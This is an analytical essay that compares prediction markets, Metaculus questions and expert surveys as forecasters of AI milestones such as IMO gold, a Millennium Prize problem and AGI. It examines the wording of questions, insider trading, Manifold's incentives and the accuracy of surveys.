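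Small differences in wording affected both the prices of these markets and how they were settled. Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* required a model that its developer had released, or described in detail, before the contest. It had nine traders and stood at 12% when the broader markets were near 40%. Another Manifold market, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), required a model that at least some people outside the lab could use. Its creator settled it as NO on July 29, days after two AI systems had won gold.

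Polymarket had a contract on whether "any AI" would win IMO gold in 2025. Struct, a site that lists Polymarket's trades, shows 929 traders, $1 million in trading, and purchases of YES at 0.1 cents. The rules probably explain that price. Only two prize competitions could establish a win, and one of them, the IMO Grand Challenge, required the AI to be open source before the contest began. Yudkowsky noticed this condition when he made his forecast and called it a "foolish little real-world obstacle". A researcher who later looked up only the price could conclude that no AI had come close.

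### A Millennium Prize problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. Six were still open at the start of 2026. In September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had resolved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe moving fluids. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, reports that the company set its AI agents to work after hearing rumors of other solutions, and that they finished in about 88 hours. Two mathematicians, one employed by Anthropic, had used AI models heavily for almost a year on related problems before their own breakthrough in August.

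People had been forecasting such an event for years. Manifold's *Will an AI System Solve One of the Remaining Millennium Prize Problems* was open by mid-2023 and had a deadline of June 2025. It had 48 traders and a pool of Ṁ1,000, and it resolved NO. Two years before the deadline, one commenter put the chance at about 5%. The same question on Metaculus, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* by clearthis and Caracoa, stood at 1% with 73 forecasters. Both crowds were right to expect NO, but they deserve only modest credit because almost nobody expected anything else. The event came a little over 14 months after the deadline.

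Markets with later deadlines had higher prices. Manifold quoted *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI*, which covers an AI solution "by the end of 2028", at 24% and later at 27%. Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* stood at 31%. Two other markets split the future into periods, starting with 2025 to 2029. The price for that first period was 55% in Manifold's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* and 31% in Manifold's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*.

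| Manifold market on an AI solution | Traders | Pool | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| "By the end of 2028" | 117 | Ṁ1,000 | 27% |
| Before 2030 | 173 | Ṁ3,300 | 31% |
| 2025–2029, first market by period | 46 | Ṁ1,000 | 55% |
| 2025–2029, second market by period | 53 | Ṁ5,500 | 31% |

The last three rows have nearly the same wording and the same deadline, yet their prices differ by as much as 24 points. The outlier had only Ṁ2,400 in trades, compared with Ṁ66,000 in the "before 2030" market. A trader could have bought at 31% in one market and sold at 55% in another, but might have had to wait until 2030 for the profit. The 55% price turned out to be closest to the outcome, probably by chance.

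None of these markets can pay out on OpenAI's news alone. The "before 2030" market requires a peer-reviewed paper or the Clay Institute's acceptance, and it doesn't allow any new mathematical insight from people. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together. In another market, on Manifold, about an AI solving one of the problems, the reply to a question about mixed credit was that a human "cannot provide any part of the solution". Someone therefore has to decide how much those mathematicians contributed, and a trader who correctly predicted the event could still lose the bet.

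Metaculus's record on the same event is no better. In Metaculus's *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), 14 forecasters gave a median of December 2033 and a 39% chance of a date before 2030. The question requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the result. Later, with 17 forecasters, the median was December 2035 and the chance of a date before 2030 was 26.5%. The forecast had moved in the wrong direction, though the journal requirement may account for some of the expected delay because peer review can be slow.

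Forecasters were more open to AI when the question didn't involve a date. In *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, the Metaculus user isinlor (2020) asked only who or what would solve the next problem, whenever that happened. In late 2025, 230 forecasters put the chance that it would be AI at 38%, compared with 40% in an earlier copy of the question page. The forecast stayed flat through a year in which AI won its first IMO gold medals.

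Metaculus's forecasts also conflicted with each other. By early 2025, its question *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* had closed to new forecasts at 58%, with 182 forecasters. In late 2025, a separate question on when the next problem would be solved, by humans or AI, had 61 forecasters and a median of September 2031, with a 25% chance of a date before October 2028. Nobody had money tied up in either question, so opportunity cost can't explain the gap. Different groups answered two forms of the same question at different times, and most of them probably never compared the two.

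The real-money market didn't resolve the question, because its contract covered a different one. Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* resells Kalshi's contract on when the Clay Institute will announce an award. In mid-2026 it gave a 3% chance before 2027 and 38% before 2030. The 3% may well prove right, because an award can come years after a solution. Grigori Perelman solved the first of the seven problems in 2003, and the institute awarded the prize in 2010.

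### How many outcomes this really is

These questions are famous milestones for which someone happened to record a price in advance, not a random sample. People tend to open markets on milestones that seem within reach, and to keep talking about the ones that surprised them. A fair test would take every AI market that opened in a given month and wait for all of them to resolve.

The many prices above also concern only two developments, the gold medal and the Millennium problem. Both are in mathematics, and both came from the same few companies' work on AI reasoning.

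On Metaculus, 41 forecasters answered *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (qumeric, 2022), which is about the programming olympiad. Their final median was late November 2025, and the result came nearly ten months earlier, on February 3. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (Astral Codex Ten, 2021) describes an older surprise, when Metaculus's probability that a program would beat a professional at the board game Go rose from 30% to 90% after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui.

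In all of these cases AI progress came sooner than most forecasters expected, but markets on AGI itself have erred in the other direction. In early 2025 Manifold gave a 14% chance that AGI would arrive that year, while Polymarket gave a 27% chance and Kalshi a 24% chance that OpenAI would announce it. Neither happened, so there is no consistent error to correct for. AI may have advanced faster on problems with checkable answers than on whatever people mean by AGI.

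Even five independent outcomes, which is a generous count, would be too few to measure calibration, because the standard error at a price of 50% would be about 22 percentage points.

### The market on the extinction statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, was preparing a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of several leading AI companies had signed it. On May 20, ten days before publication, a Manifold user called Quinesweeper opened three markets on whether another well-known statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July.

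According to Manifold's own account, the May market opened at 50%, and traders with no evidence either way quickly bet it down to 10%. On the first day only one person, Firstuserhere, bought YES. The pool was so small that purchases of about Ṁ300, worth $3, caused visible spikes, and each time other traders pushed the price back down. Firstuserhere worked in AI and had reason to suspect a statement was coming, but did not yet know the date.

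People who did know soon joined. One of them, Hyperion, had seen the text, the signatories and the release date, and told two others, who also bet heavily on YES. CAIS privately asked Quinesweeper to delete the market, and Quinesweeper sold all their shares, which made the price dip. Manifold declined to delete the market, and the attempts to hide it attracted more attention. Some insiders then filled the comments with jokes, and a few agreed not to buy above 55% so they could keep buying at a low price.

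The site's top trader, Jack, was 95% sure that someone had inside information. He noticed that Firstuserhere was buying YES at up to 90% in the June and July markets but only at much lower prices in the May one, and reasonably concluded that the date was uncertain. He put the chance for May at 55%, bet NO, and lost. Just before the announcement, the writer Katja Grace, who had signed the statement, bought YES and raised the price from 59% to 92%.

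The early buyer was right, but the traders who reversed the spikes erased a meaningful price move within hours. In a thin market, a Ṁ300 purchase by someone with good information looks the same as one by someone trading out of boredom. An experiment with random bets on Manifold showed that meaningless moves can last for months.

Hyperion concluded that many AI markets on Manifold "are heavily insider traded". Insider trading may make prices on product releases and announcements more accurate, although the 55% agreement suggests that insiders can also hold a price down while they buy. It matters less for markets on AGI by 2030. Employees of AI companies know about models the public hasn't seen, but unlike the insiders in 2023, they haven't read the answer.

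### Why AGI prices disagree

In early 2025, Polymarket's and Kalshi's prices for an OpenAI announcement of AGI within the year were 3 points apart. Manifold's price was 10 to 13 points lower than theirs, mostly because it was for a different event, the arrival of AGI.

We can split up the 2026 spread in the same rough way. Manifold's yearly-series market on AGI before 2029 stood at 29% in April, the ten-trader market on AGI by 2030 at 50% in May, and Kalshi's contract on an announcement before 2030 at 71% in June, a spread of 42 points. A year earlier, moving the deadline from 2029 to 2030 added 9 points within the yearly series, so the deadline may account for about 9 of the 42. Another 12 points separate the two Manifold markets, which have different wording and very different numbers of traders. The last 21 are the gap between a market on AGI that outside experts recognize and one on AGI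 that a company announces. This is only an approximation, because the dates and crowds also differ, but it means that the whole spread could exist among people who agree completely about how fast AI will improve.

Differing definitions of AGI can also hide a change of opinion. In February 2021, Metaculus's median for the "first AGI" was 2036, with a 50% range from 2029 to 2059. As Astral Codex Ten explains, that question required a single system to pass a Turing test, do well on the math SAT and a language test, and play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The Metaculus question that people usually quote now also requires robotic skills. Its median was around mid-2030 in early 2025 and October 2032 about a year later. The 2032 median is only four years earlier than the 2036 one, but it is for a harder task, so opinion has probably shifted by more than four years since 2021.

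Closing dates can be wrong as well. The Manifold market on a Millennium problem "by the end of 2028" closes at the end of 2027, as a commenter pointed out, so traders may have been pricing different deadlines. Another user asked the market's participants how to distinguish solving a problem from helping a mathematician. Someone answered with examples of what would and wouldn't count, but the reply was that these still left no way to judge a new case.

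A market's price can also reflect doubts about how it will be resolved. The main IMO market was to be resolved by Christiano or Yudkowsky, who hadn't meant quite the same thing. Yudkowsky had written about the capability existing by the end of 2025, and Christiano about an AI built before the contest. Christiano published a long note on how he would rule, covering time limits, grading and whether a company could adjust its system after seeing the problems. One trader on Manifold still stayed out, because the result would depend on whether two people thought the test was fair, and "there's no way to be >80% confident in that". If most traders felt the same way, the price could not have gone far above 80% even if everyone had been sure that an AI would win gold.

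The creator of the market on publicly accessible models had to rule on a case like this. A paper reported that an existing public model could solve most of the problems with the right prompting, and a trader asked for more time. The creator refused, arguing that the researchers had given the model hints and that people who know a solution can steer a model towards it. The creator also offered to pay YES bettors twice their lost winnings if the same prompting method worked on the next year's contest. The ruling was careful, but another creator could have decided differently without breaking the written rules.

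Benchmarks can be changed or discontinued before a market resolves, though they look more objective. METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, publishes a "time horizon" for each model, which is the length of task the model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025) was a market on the highest figure among models released by the end of August 2026. When it opened, the record was 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 26 traders put 42% on figures below 8 hours, 27% on 8–12 hours, and 31% on anything longer. The creator would refund everyone if METR changed its tests too much for a fair comparison.

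A commenter on that market quoted an informal poll in which METR's staff gave, on average, a 68% chance of a time horizon above 16 hours by the end of 2026. The market gave only a 15% chance of 16 hours or more, but its deadline was four months earlier. If time horizons double every five months, 16 hours in December corresponds to about 9 hours in August, and the market gave roughly an even chance of reaching that. The staff also gave a 40% chance that their question would be ambiguous. If the market had the same chance of being refunded, a price of 27% on one range would mean only a 16% chance that it pays out on that range.

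### Whether Manifold's incentives corrupt its prices

Manifold argues on its calibration page that either prediction markets beat experts, or experts could make a lot of money by correcting them. But experts who correct Manifold's own markets can earn only mana, its play money, and some Manifold users say the site distributes mana badly.

The richest traders on Manifold may not be the best forecasters, because users have had many other ways to get rich. They could earn mana, the site's play money, by asking popular questions or by betting on whether they would finish their own chores. They could also win huge sums in markets that depended only on how much other rich users would spend. Some users made reckless bets with borrowed mana and abandoned their accounts if they lost, and several of the highest earners used extra accounts to transfer mana to themselves. Markets often stayed open after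 the answer was public, which rewarded reading the news quickly more than forecasting.

Defenders answer that most of this dates from Manifold's early years. After an overhaul in 2024, creators had to fund their own pools, which removed most of the free mana and gave creators a reason to close markets before the answer was known. Manifold also hid the spending contests. The biggest winner of the most famous contest has since lost all those winnings on bad predictions, and the runner-up is one of the site's best traders on ordinary questions. The richest traders have about ten times as much mana as the richest creators who aren't also top traders. If bad forecasters keep losing, the wealth they started with should matter less each year.

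Part of this defense no longer holds, because Manifold has brought back the loans that the overhaul ended. Those loans had let people bet more than they owned, though the current borrowing limits should prevent the worst abuses.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed. In a forecasting contest in Manifold's first year, its prices did worse than a simple average of forecasts from the same number of contestants. Defenders say that few of today's best traders took part, and that prices since mid-2023 have shown no bias towards YES. The 2026 analysis did find such a bias, but it pooled all years and had the flaws described above. The overhaul also introduced trading fees of around 3.5% on a bet at 50%, which could leave a price nearly 2 points from where traders think it should be. That error is small compared with the 24-point gap between two nearly identical Millennium markets.

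A more troubling complaint is that a few rich users have held the prices of some long-dated markets, often on AI extinction, at the level they wanted, knowing they would probably lose mana. They may have sincerely wanted to warn people. In a busy market that ends next month, other traders could easily profit by betting against such a user, and the price would soon recover. In a market that ends in 2030, they would have to wait years for the same profit. Moving the ten-trader AGI market to 99% would take less than Ṁ1,000, and one trader in an earlier discussion of loans had about Ṁ2 million.

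## The record of expert surveys and panels on AI

One wealthy trader can hold a thin market at a chosen price, but nobody can do that to a survey that counts each person's answer once. Answering also ties up no money, so someone who thinks a price of 20% should be 5%, but wouldn't wait years to profit from it, can still write 5%. Researchers can also use surveys to ask about human extinction, because respondents aren't relying on a payout they would have to be alive to collect. However, respondents have little reason to think hard before answering or to update an answer that has gone out of date.

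### What published researchers expected

AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report on two rounds. The summer 2022 round had 738 participants who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences (17% of those invited). The October 2023 round had 2,778 participants from six publication venues (15% of those invited).

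The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a milestone termed high-level machine intelligence. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2060 in the first round. In the second, they gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Respondents also estimated when AI could do each of 39 narrower tasks. A task counted as feasible once a leading lab could build a system for it in less than a year if it chose to.

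AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and released the results in 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives the median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, as about 2054. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

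Fewer people produced that date than the survey's title suggests. In the 2023 round, each respondent saw only four of the 39 tasks, so each date came from about 250 people. If AI Impacts divided the 2024 tasks the same way, about 150 researchers answered the question about mathematics. That is still far too many for sampling error to explain a 28-year miss, so researchers did think this was far off. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem.

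### How the wording changes the date

In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the two dates should be close. The answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. In the 2022 survey, they were 2060 and 2164.

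Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the 69-year gap between the answers about tasks and the answers about jobs. Before the question about all jobs, respondents gave dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about a specific job, such as a surgeon's, may have brought to mind obstacles that they didn't think of when asked about "every task". Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but that difference seems unlikely to explain a gap this large.

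Survey forecasts also vary with the wording of the question, which matters when comparing them with a market. Half of the respondents gave the years by which the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away (about 2040) in the first group and 34 years away (about 2057) in the second. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

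A market on AGI by 2030 fixes the year and has traders estimate the probability, as the second version of the question does. Comparing its price with the 2047 date will make the experts seem closer to the traders than if they had all answered that version.

The published dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. They fit a smooth curve to each respondent's three points and then average the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement. For example, someone who gives a 30% chance within 50 years hasn't said when the chance will reach 50%, so analysts take that year from the fitted curve. The date of 2116 is 93 years after the survey, so it probably depends considerably on the shape of the curves.

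### Who answers

About 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2023 did not take part. If people who expect AGI soon were more likely to respond, the survey's forecast dates will be too early. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying participants and revealing little about the content in advance, and it found no sign of a large bias. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so enthusiasts probably didn't dominate the sample. However, this also means most of the forecasts came from people who had not thought extensively about the question.

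In the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one critic estimated that participants had received $138,000 in total, or about $50 each. The critic suggested inviting a random 4,000 researchers instead and paying them perhaps $100 each, so that more of them would reply. A commenter on AI Impacts' post about the survey doubted that nonresponse bias could be very large. For a view held by 20% of all researchers to be held by 40% of respondents, people with that view would have to be about 2.7 times as likely to respond as everyone else, and an invitation to a survey on "progress in AI" gives them no obvious reason to be. Response rates can also be much lower than 15%, and AI Impacts' FAQ on its survey methods mentions a larger survey of AI researchers with a rate of 4%.

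Who is surveyed can matter more than any bias of this kind. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people, recruited mainly through X and its newsletter on AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes them as fairly junior. Nearly three-quarters had some experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half of the 421 expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, while the AI Impacts survey had produced a date of 2047 using the same definition. News from the little over a year between the surveys may explain part of that 17-year difference, but most of it probably comes from who answered.

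### The persuasion tournament

Nobody can yet score these dates for human-level AI, but a 2022 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, also asked about nearer events. It brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists, partly to see whether people with opposing views on catastrophic risks could persuade each other. The institute has now scored the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

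The table shows the probabilities the two groups gave to the results AI achieved. MATH has competition problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
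| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A low figure here isn't necessarily a mistake. If the benchmark figures are the probabilities given to a score at least as high as the actual one, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would give less than 25% a quarter of the time. The experts' 43.5% on QuALITY is therefore not a miss, and their figures for MATH and MMLU are only mild misses. The superforecasters' figures are harder to excuse, because all four are at or below about 20%. But the four results are closely related, because faster-than-expected progress in language models after 2022 affected all of them.

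Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

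Individual forecasters also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen, which such rules predict well. Even so, a forecast of AI progress should get much weight only if there is evidence that it improves on a trend line.

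Superforecasters and AI experts in the tournament disagreed widely about the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues quote median estimates of 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The organizers had hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose long-term views to trust, but it had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks.

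The most accurate forecasters did not favor one side, so identifying them doesn't settle the argument. This doesn't show that short-term skill is useless for long-term questions, because nobody knows the long-term answers yet. The participants' accuracy was also so similar that 38 questions may have been too few to rank them reliably.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, which will show how well people forecast AI eight years ahead. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The Manifold market on AGI by 2030, which has different criteria, stood at 50% almost four years later.

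### A panel that answers every month

The institute's newer project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), it includes 339 experts, among them computer scientists, economists and people from the AI industry. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Panelists receive a new survey every month and explain their reasoning in writing. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey.

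In April and May 2026, LEAP asked when most of its panelists would agree that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labor.

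The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it did, they gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

The experts' median date of 2050 for AGI assumes that it arrives this century, and they put a 20% chance on it not doing so. Multiplying the probability for each date by 0.8 to account for this gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance then reaches 50% in about 2057. These figures are approximate, because multiplying the medians of two separate questions doesn't necessarily give the median of the combined forecast.

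On these figures, the panel's chance of AGI by 2030 must be well below 20%, while the Manifold price was 50% in the same month. Part of the gap comes from the definitions. The market requires a system to match experts in at least five domains, while the panel's definition covers every desk job. The panelists were also forecasting the panel's own future opinion. Someone who expects AGI in 2035, but thinks the other panelists will take five years to agree that it has arrived, should answer 2040.

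*Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. A commenter who checked the underlying report argued that this summary significantly misreported the answers to that question.

The medians also hide wide disagreement. LEAP asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The median was 60%, but Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the top quarter of experts gave 81% and the bottom quarter 30%. This question is looser than the one AI Impacts asked, because help from AI counts. Even so, 60% by 2040 looks much better in hindsight than a median date of 2054. But few panelists can have expected a solution within a year or so. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, gave only a 7% chance of one by the end of 2027.

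### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasts with shorter deadlines better show who has been right. The table combines forecasts from the AI Digest survey, LEAP and Todd. FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems whose answers a computer can check. SWE-bench Verified tests programming, Cybench tests cybersecurity skills, and OSWorld tests simple computer use. Revenue is annualized.

| Question | Forecast by | Forecast | Result |
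|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 60% | 72.6% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem, 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 2% | about 0.6% |
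| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Longest software task done with 80% success, end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8 |

The AI Digest respondents forecast benchmarks well, though they predicted too little progress on Cybench and too much on SWE-bench. They underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later, so skill at forecasting next year's benchmark scores doesn't seem to depend on one's view of AGI. The group expected fast progress, but its success on benchmarks therefore doesn't seem to support early dates for AGI.

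The forecasts for 2026 have fared worse. The record on METR's measure of how long a software task AI can complete was 1.5 hours when LEAP's survey opened on April 20. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR reported a model at just over 3 hours on May 8, three days before the survey closed.

An earlier LEAP survey, in November and December 2025, asked about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. However, a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them, so AI as a whole had gained two. The forecast was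 certainly too low, but the jump can look less dramatic when measured in problems solved.

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI progress, superforecasters and the public most and AI experts somewhat less. Two of his explanations apply to anyone who extrapolates. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and many forecasts for 2026, including his, fell halfway between the faster trend and the old one. He had also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, the same amount of progress that raises a score from 2% to 4% later raises it from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

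Todd's count probably slightly overstates how much forecasters underestimated progress, because he was writing in October about several forecasts for the end of December. If a quantity is rising, it can pass a forecast that is too low at any time, but we can't tell that a forecast is too high until the deadline. For example, Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. But this timing can't explain an error as large as the one on FrontierMath.

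According to Todd, the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen within six months, it usually took between six and 18. But a threefold delay would matter to a funder, because at the same ratio, AGI predicted in four years could take twelve.

Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would have little visible effect on GDP and employment by now. They deserve modest credit, because simply predicting no change would also have been right. Still, the small effect so far is a reason not to treat faster benchmark progress as proof that everything else will come early. An AGI question that depends on test scores might resolve years before one that depends on economic effects.

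### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in 2025. It describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. It makes many dated predictions, so it is one of the few aggressive forecasts that anyone can check point by point.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both worked on AI 2027, estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario. A prediction set for ten months ahead that took 20 months to come true would count as a pace of 50%. In February 2026, they put the overall pace at about 65%. SWE-bench scores were well behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion several months late.

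The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo first grouped related predictions and got 58% to 66%. Counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They consider the grouped figures better, which makes sense because five predictions about one trend shouldn't count five times. By July 2026, new data had raised their estimate to about 75%.

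Then their view changed quickly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) drew on METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. They calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which was five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given under a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

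All of the contributors now expect AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. In February, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding alone was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, so the new dates depend heavily on an uncertain estimate of the speed-up. They do show how far the forecasts of a small group that follows the evidence closely can move in nine months. A large survey taken at the start of that period would not reflect the change.

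### Old answers and weak incentives

The AI Impacts surveys are especially prone to this problem. The even-chance date for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, so a six-year-old result would have seemed usable. Over the next 14 months, the date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. That figure is still quoted today, but it reflects what researchers thought in October 2023. The 2024 survey took so long to come out that events had overtaken its forecast about mathematics, or nearly had, by the time readers first saw it.

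Surveying a new sample each time makes it hard to tell whether people changed their minds or different people answered. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2019 survey, found no significant change overall since 2016. But among people who had also answered the earlier survey, the combined forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076.

Because a panel surveys the same people repeatedly, it can separate changes of mind from changes in who responds. LEAP has asked twice how important a technology AI will be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. But three-quarters of participants moved by no more than one point, perhaps because the news confirmed their views or because they hadn't reconsidered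 them much.

Answers to a monthly survey can still go out of date. LEAP covers new topics each month and first repeated a question after nine months. An expert who changes their mind about AGI in the meantime can't correct the published figure, whereas a trader who is willing to wait for the payout can bet the same day.

The AI Impacts surveys pay participants the same amount regardless of how accurate their answers are or how long they spend on them. Organizers could pay for accuracy on next year's benchmark scores, but they can't pay for an accurate forecast about 2050 until 2050. The same long wait makes prices in long-dated markets hard to trust. LEAP's organizers have worked on ways to reward honest long-range forecasts without waiting for the outcome. For now they rely mainly on panelists' willingness to take the task seriously, and Todd describes his own forecasts for the panel as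 "rushed".

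## How far traders and surveyed experts share people and errors

In an online argument about catastrophic risk from AI, one commenter pointed out that Manifold, Metaculus and expert surveys all gave figures of 5–10%, and took this as a sign that none of the methods was badly wrong. Another replied that it only showed the sources were highly correlated. Which of them is right depends on whether the traders and the experts reached their figures independently.

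### Who trades and who answers

No published study appears to have measured how many Manifold traders also forecast on Metaculus or sit on an expert panel such as LEAP, but there are individual examples of overlap. Katja Grace, who bought YES in Manifold's market on the extinction statement, is also the lead author of AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers. One critic of Manifold reported ranking reasonably well on both Manifold and Metaculus. Matching usernames on the two sites' leaderboards would give a minimum for the overlap, but it would miss people who use different names and wouldn't work for anonymous surveys.

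Manifold had around 10,000 active users in December 2023, and *How manipulable are prediction markets?* notes that many of them are interested in effective altruism. Funders from that movement have supported both Manifold and Metaculus. One Manifold user asked about 150 others about Newcomb's problem (*Survey Results Pt. 4*), in which a near-perfect predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it expects you to take that box alone and leave a second box containing $1,000. Philosophers are split, with slightly more in favor of taking both boxes. Among the Manifold users, 129 would take only the closed box, 13 would take both, and 11 were undecided.

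The survey's author had expected the closed box to win because it is the usual answer among rationalists, an online community that has discussed AI risk for many years. The respondents were volunteers, and their views on a puzzle aren't direct evidence of their views on AGI. But if they learned about decision theory from the same websites, they may also have learned about AI there. Metaculus has surveyed its own forecasters too, but its published takeaways cover the features they want, not who they are.

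The AI Impacts respondents, few of whom had thought extensively about when AGI would arrive, probably overlap least with Manifold's traders. LEAP's panel is harder to judge because it includes people from the AI industry who may well follow these markets.

### Copying

A price can match another forecast even if no one contributed to both. The description of the ten-trader market on AGI by 2030 quotes both Metaculus and an AI Impacts survey. One person who trusted either source could have moved the price to match it with a small bet, and nobody could have known this from the price alone.

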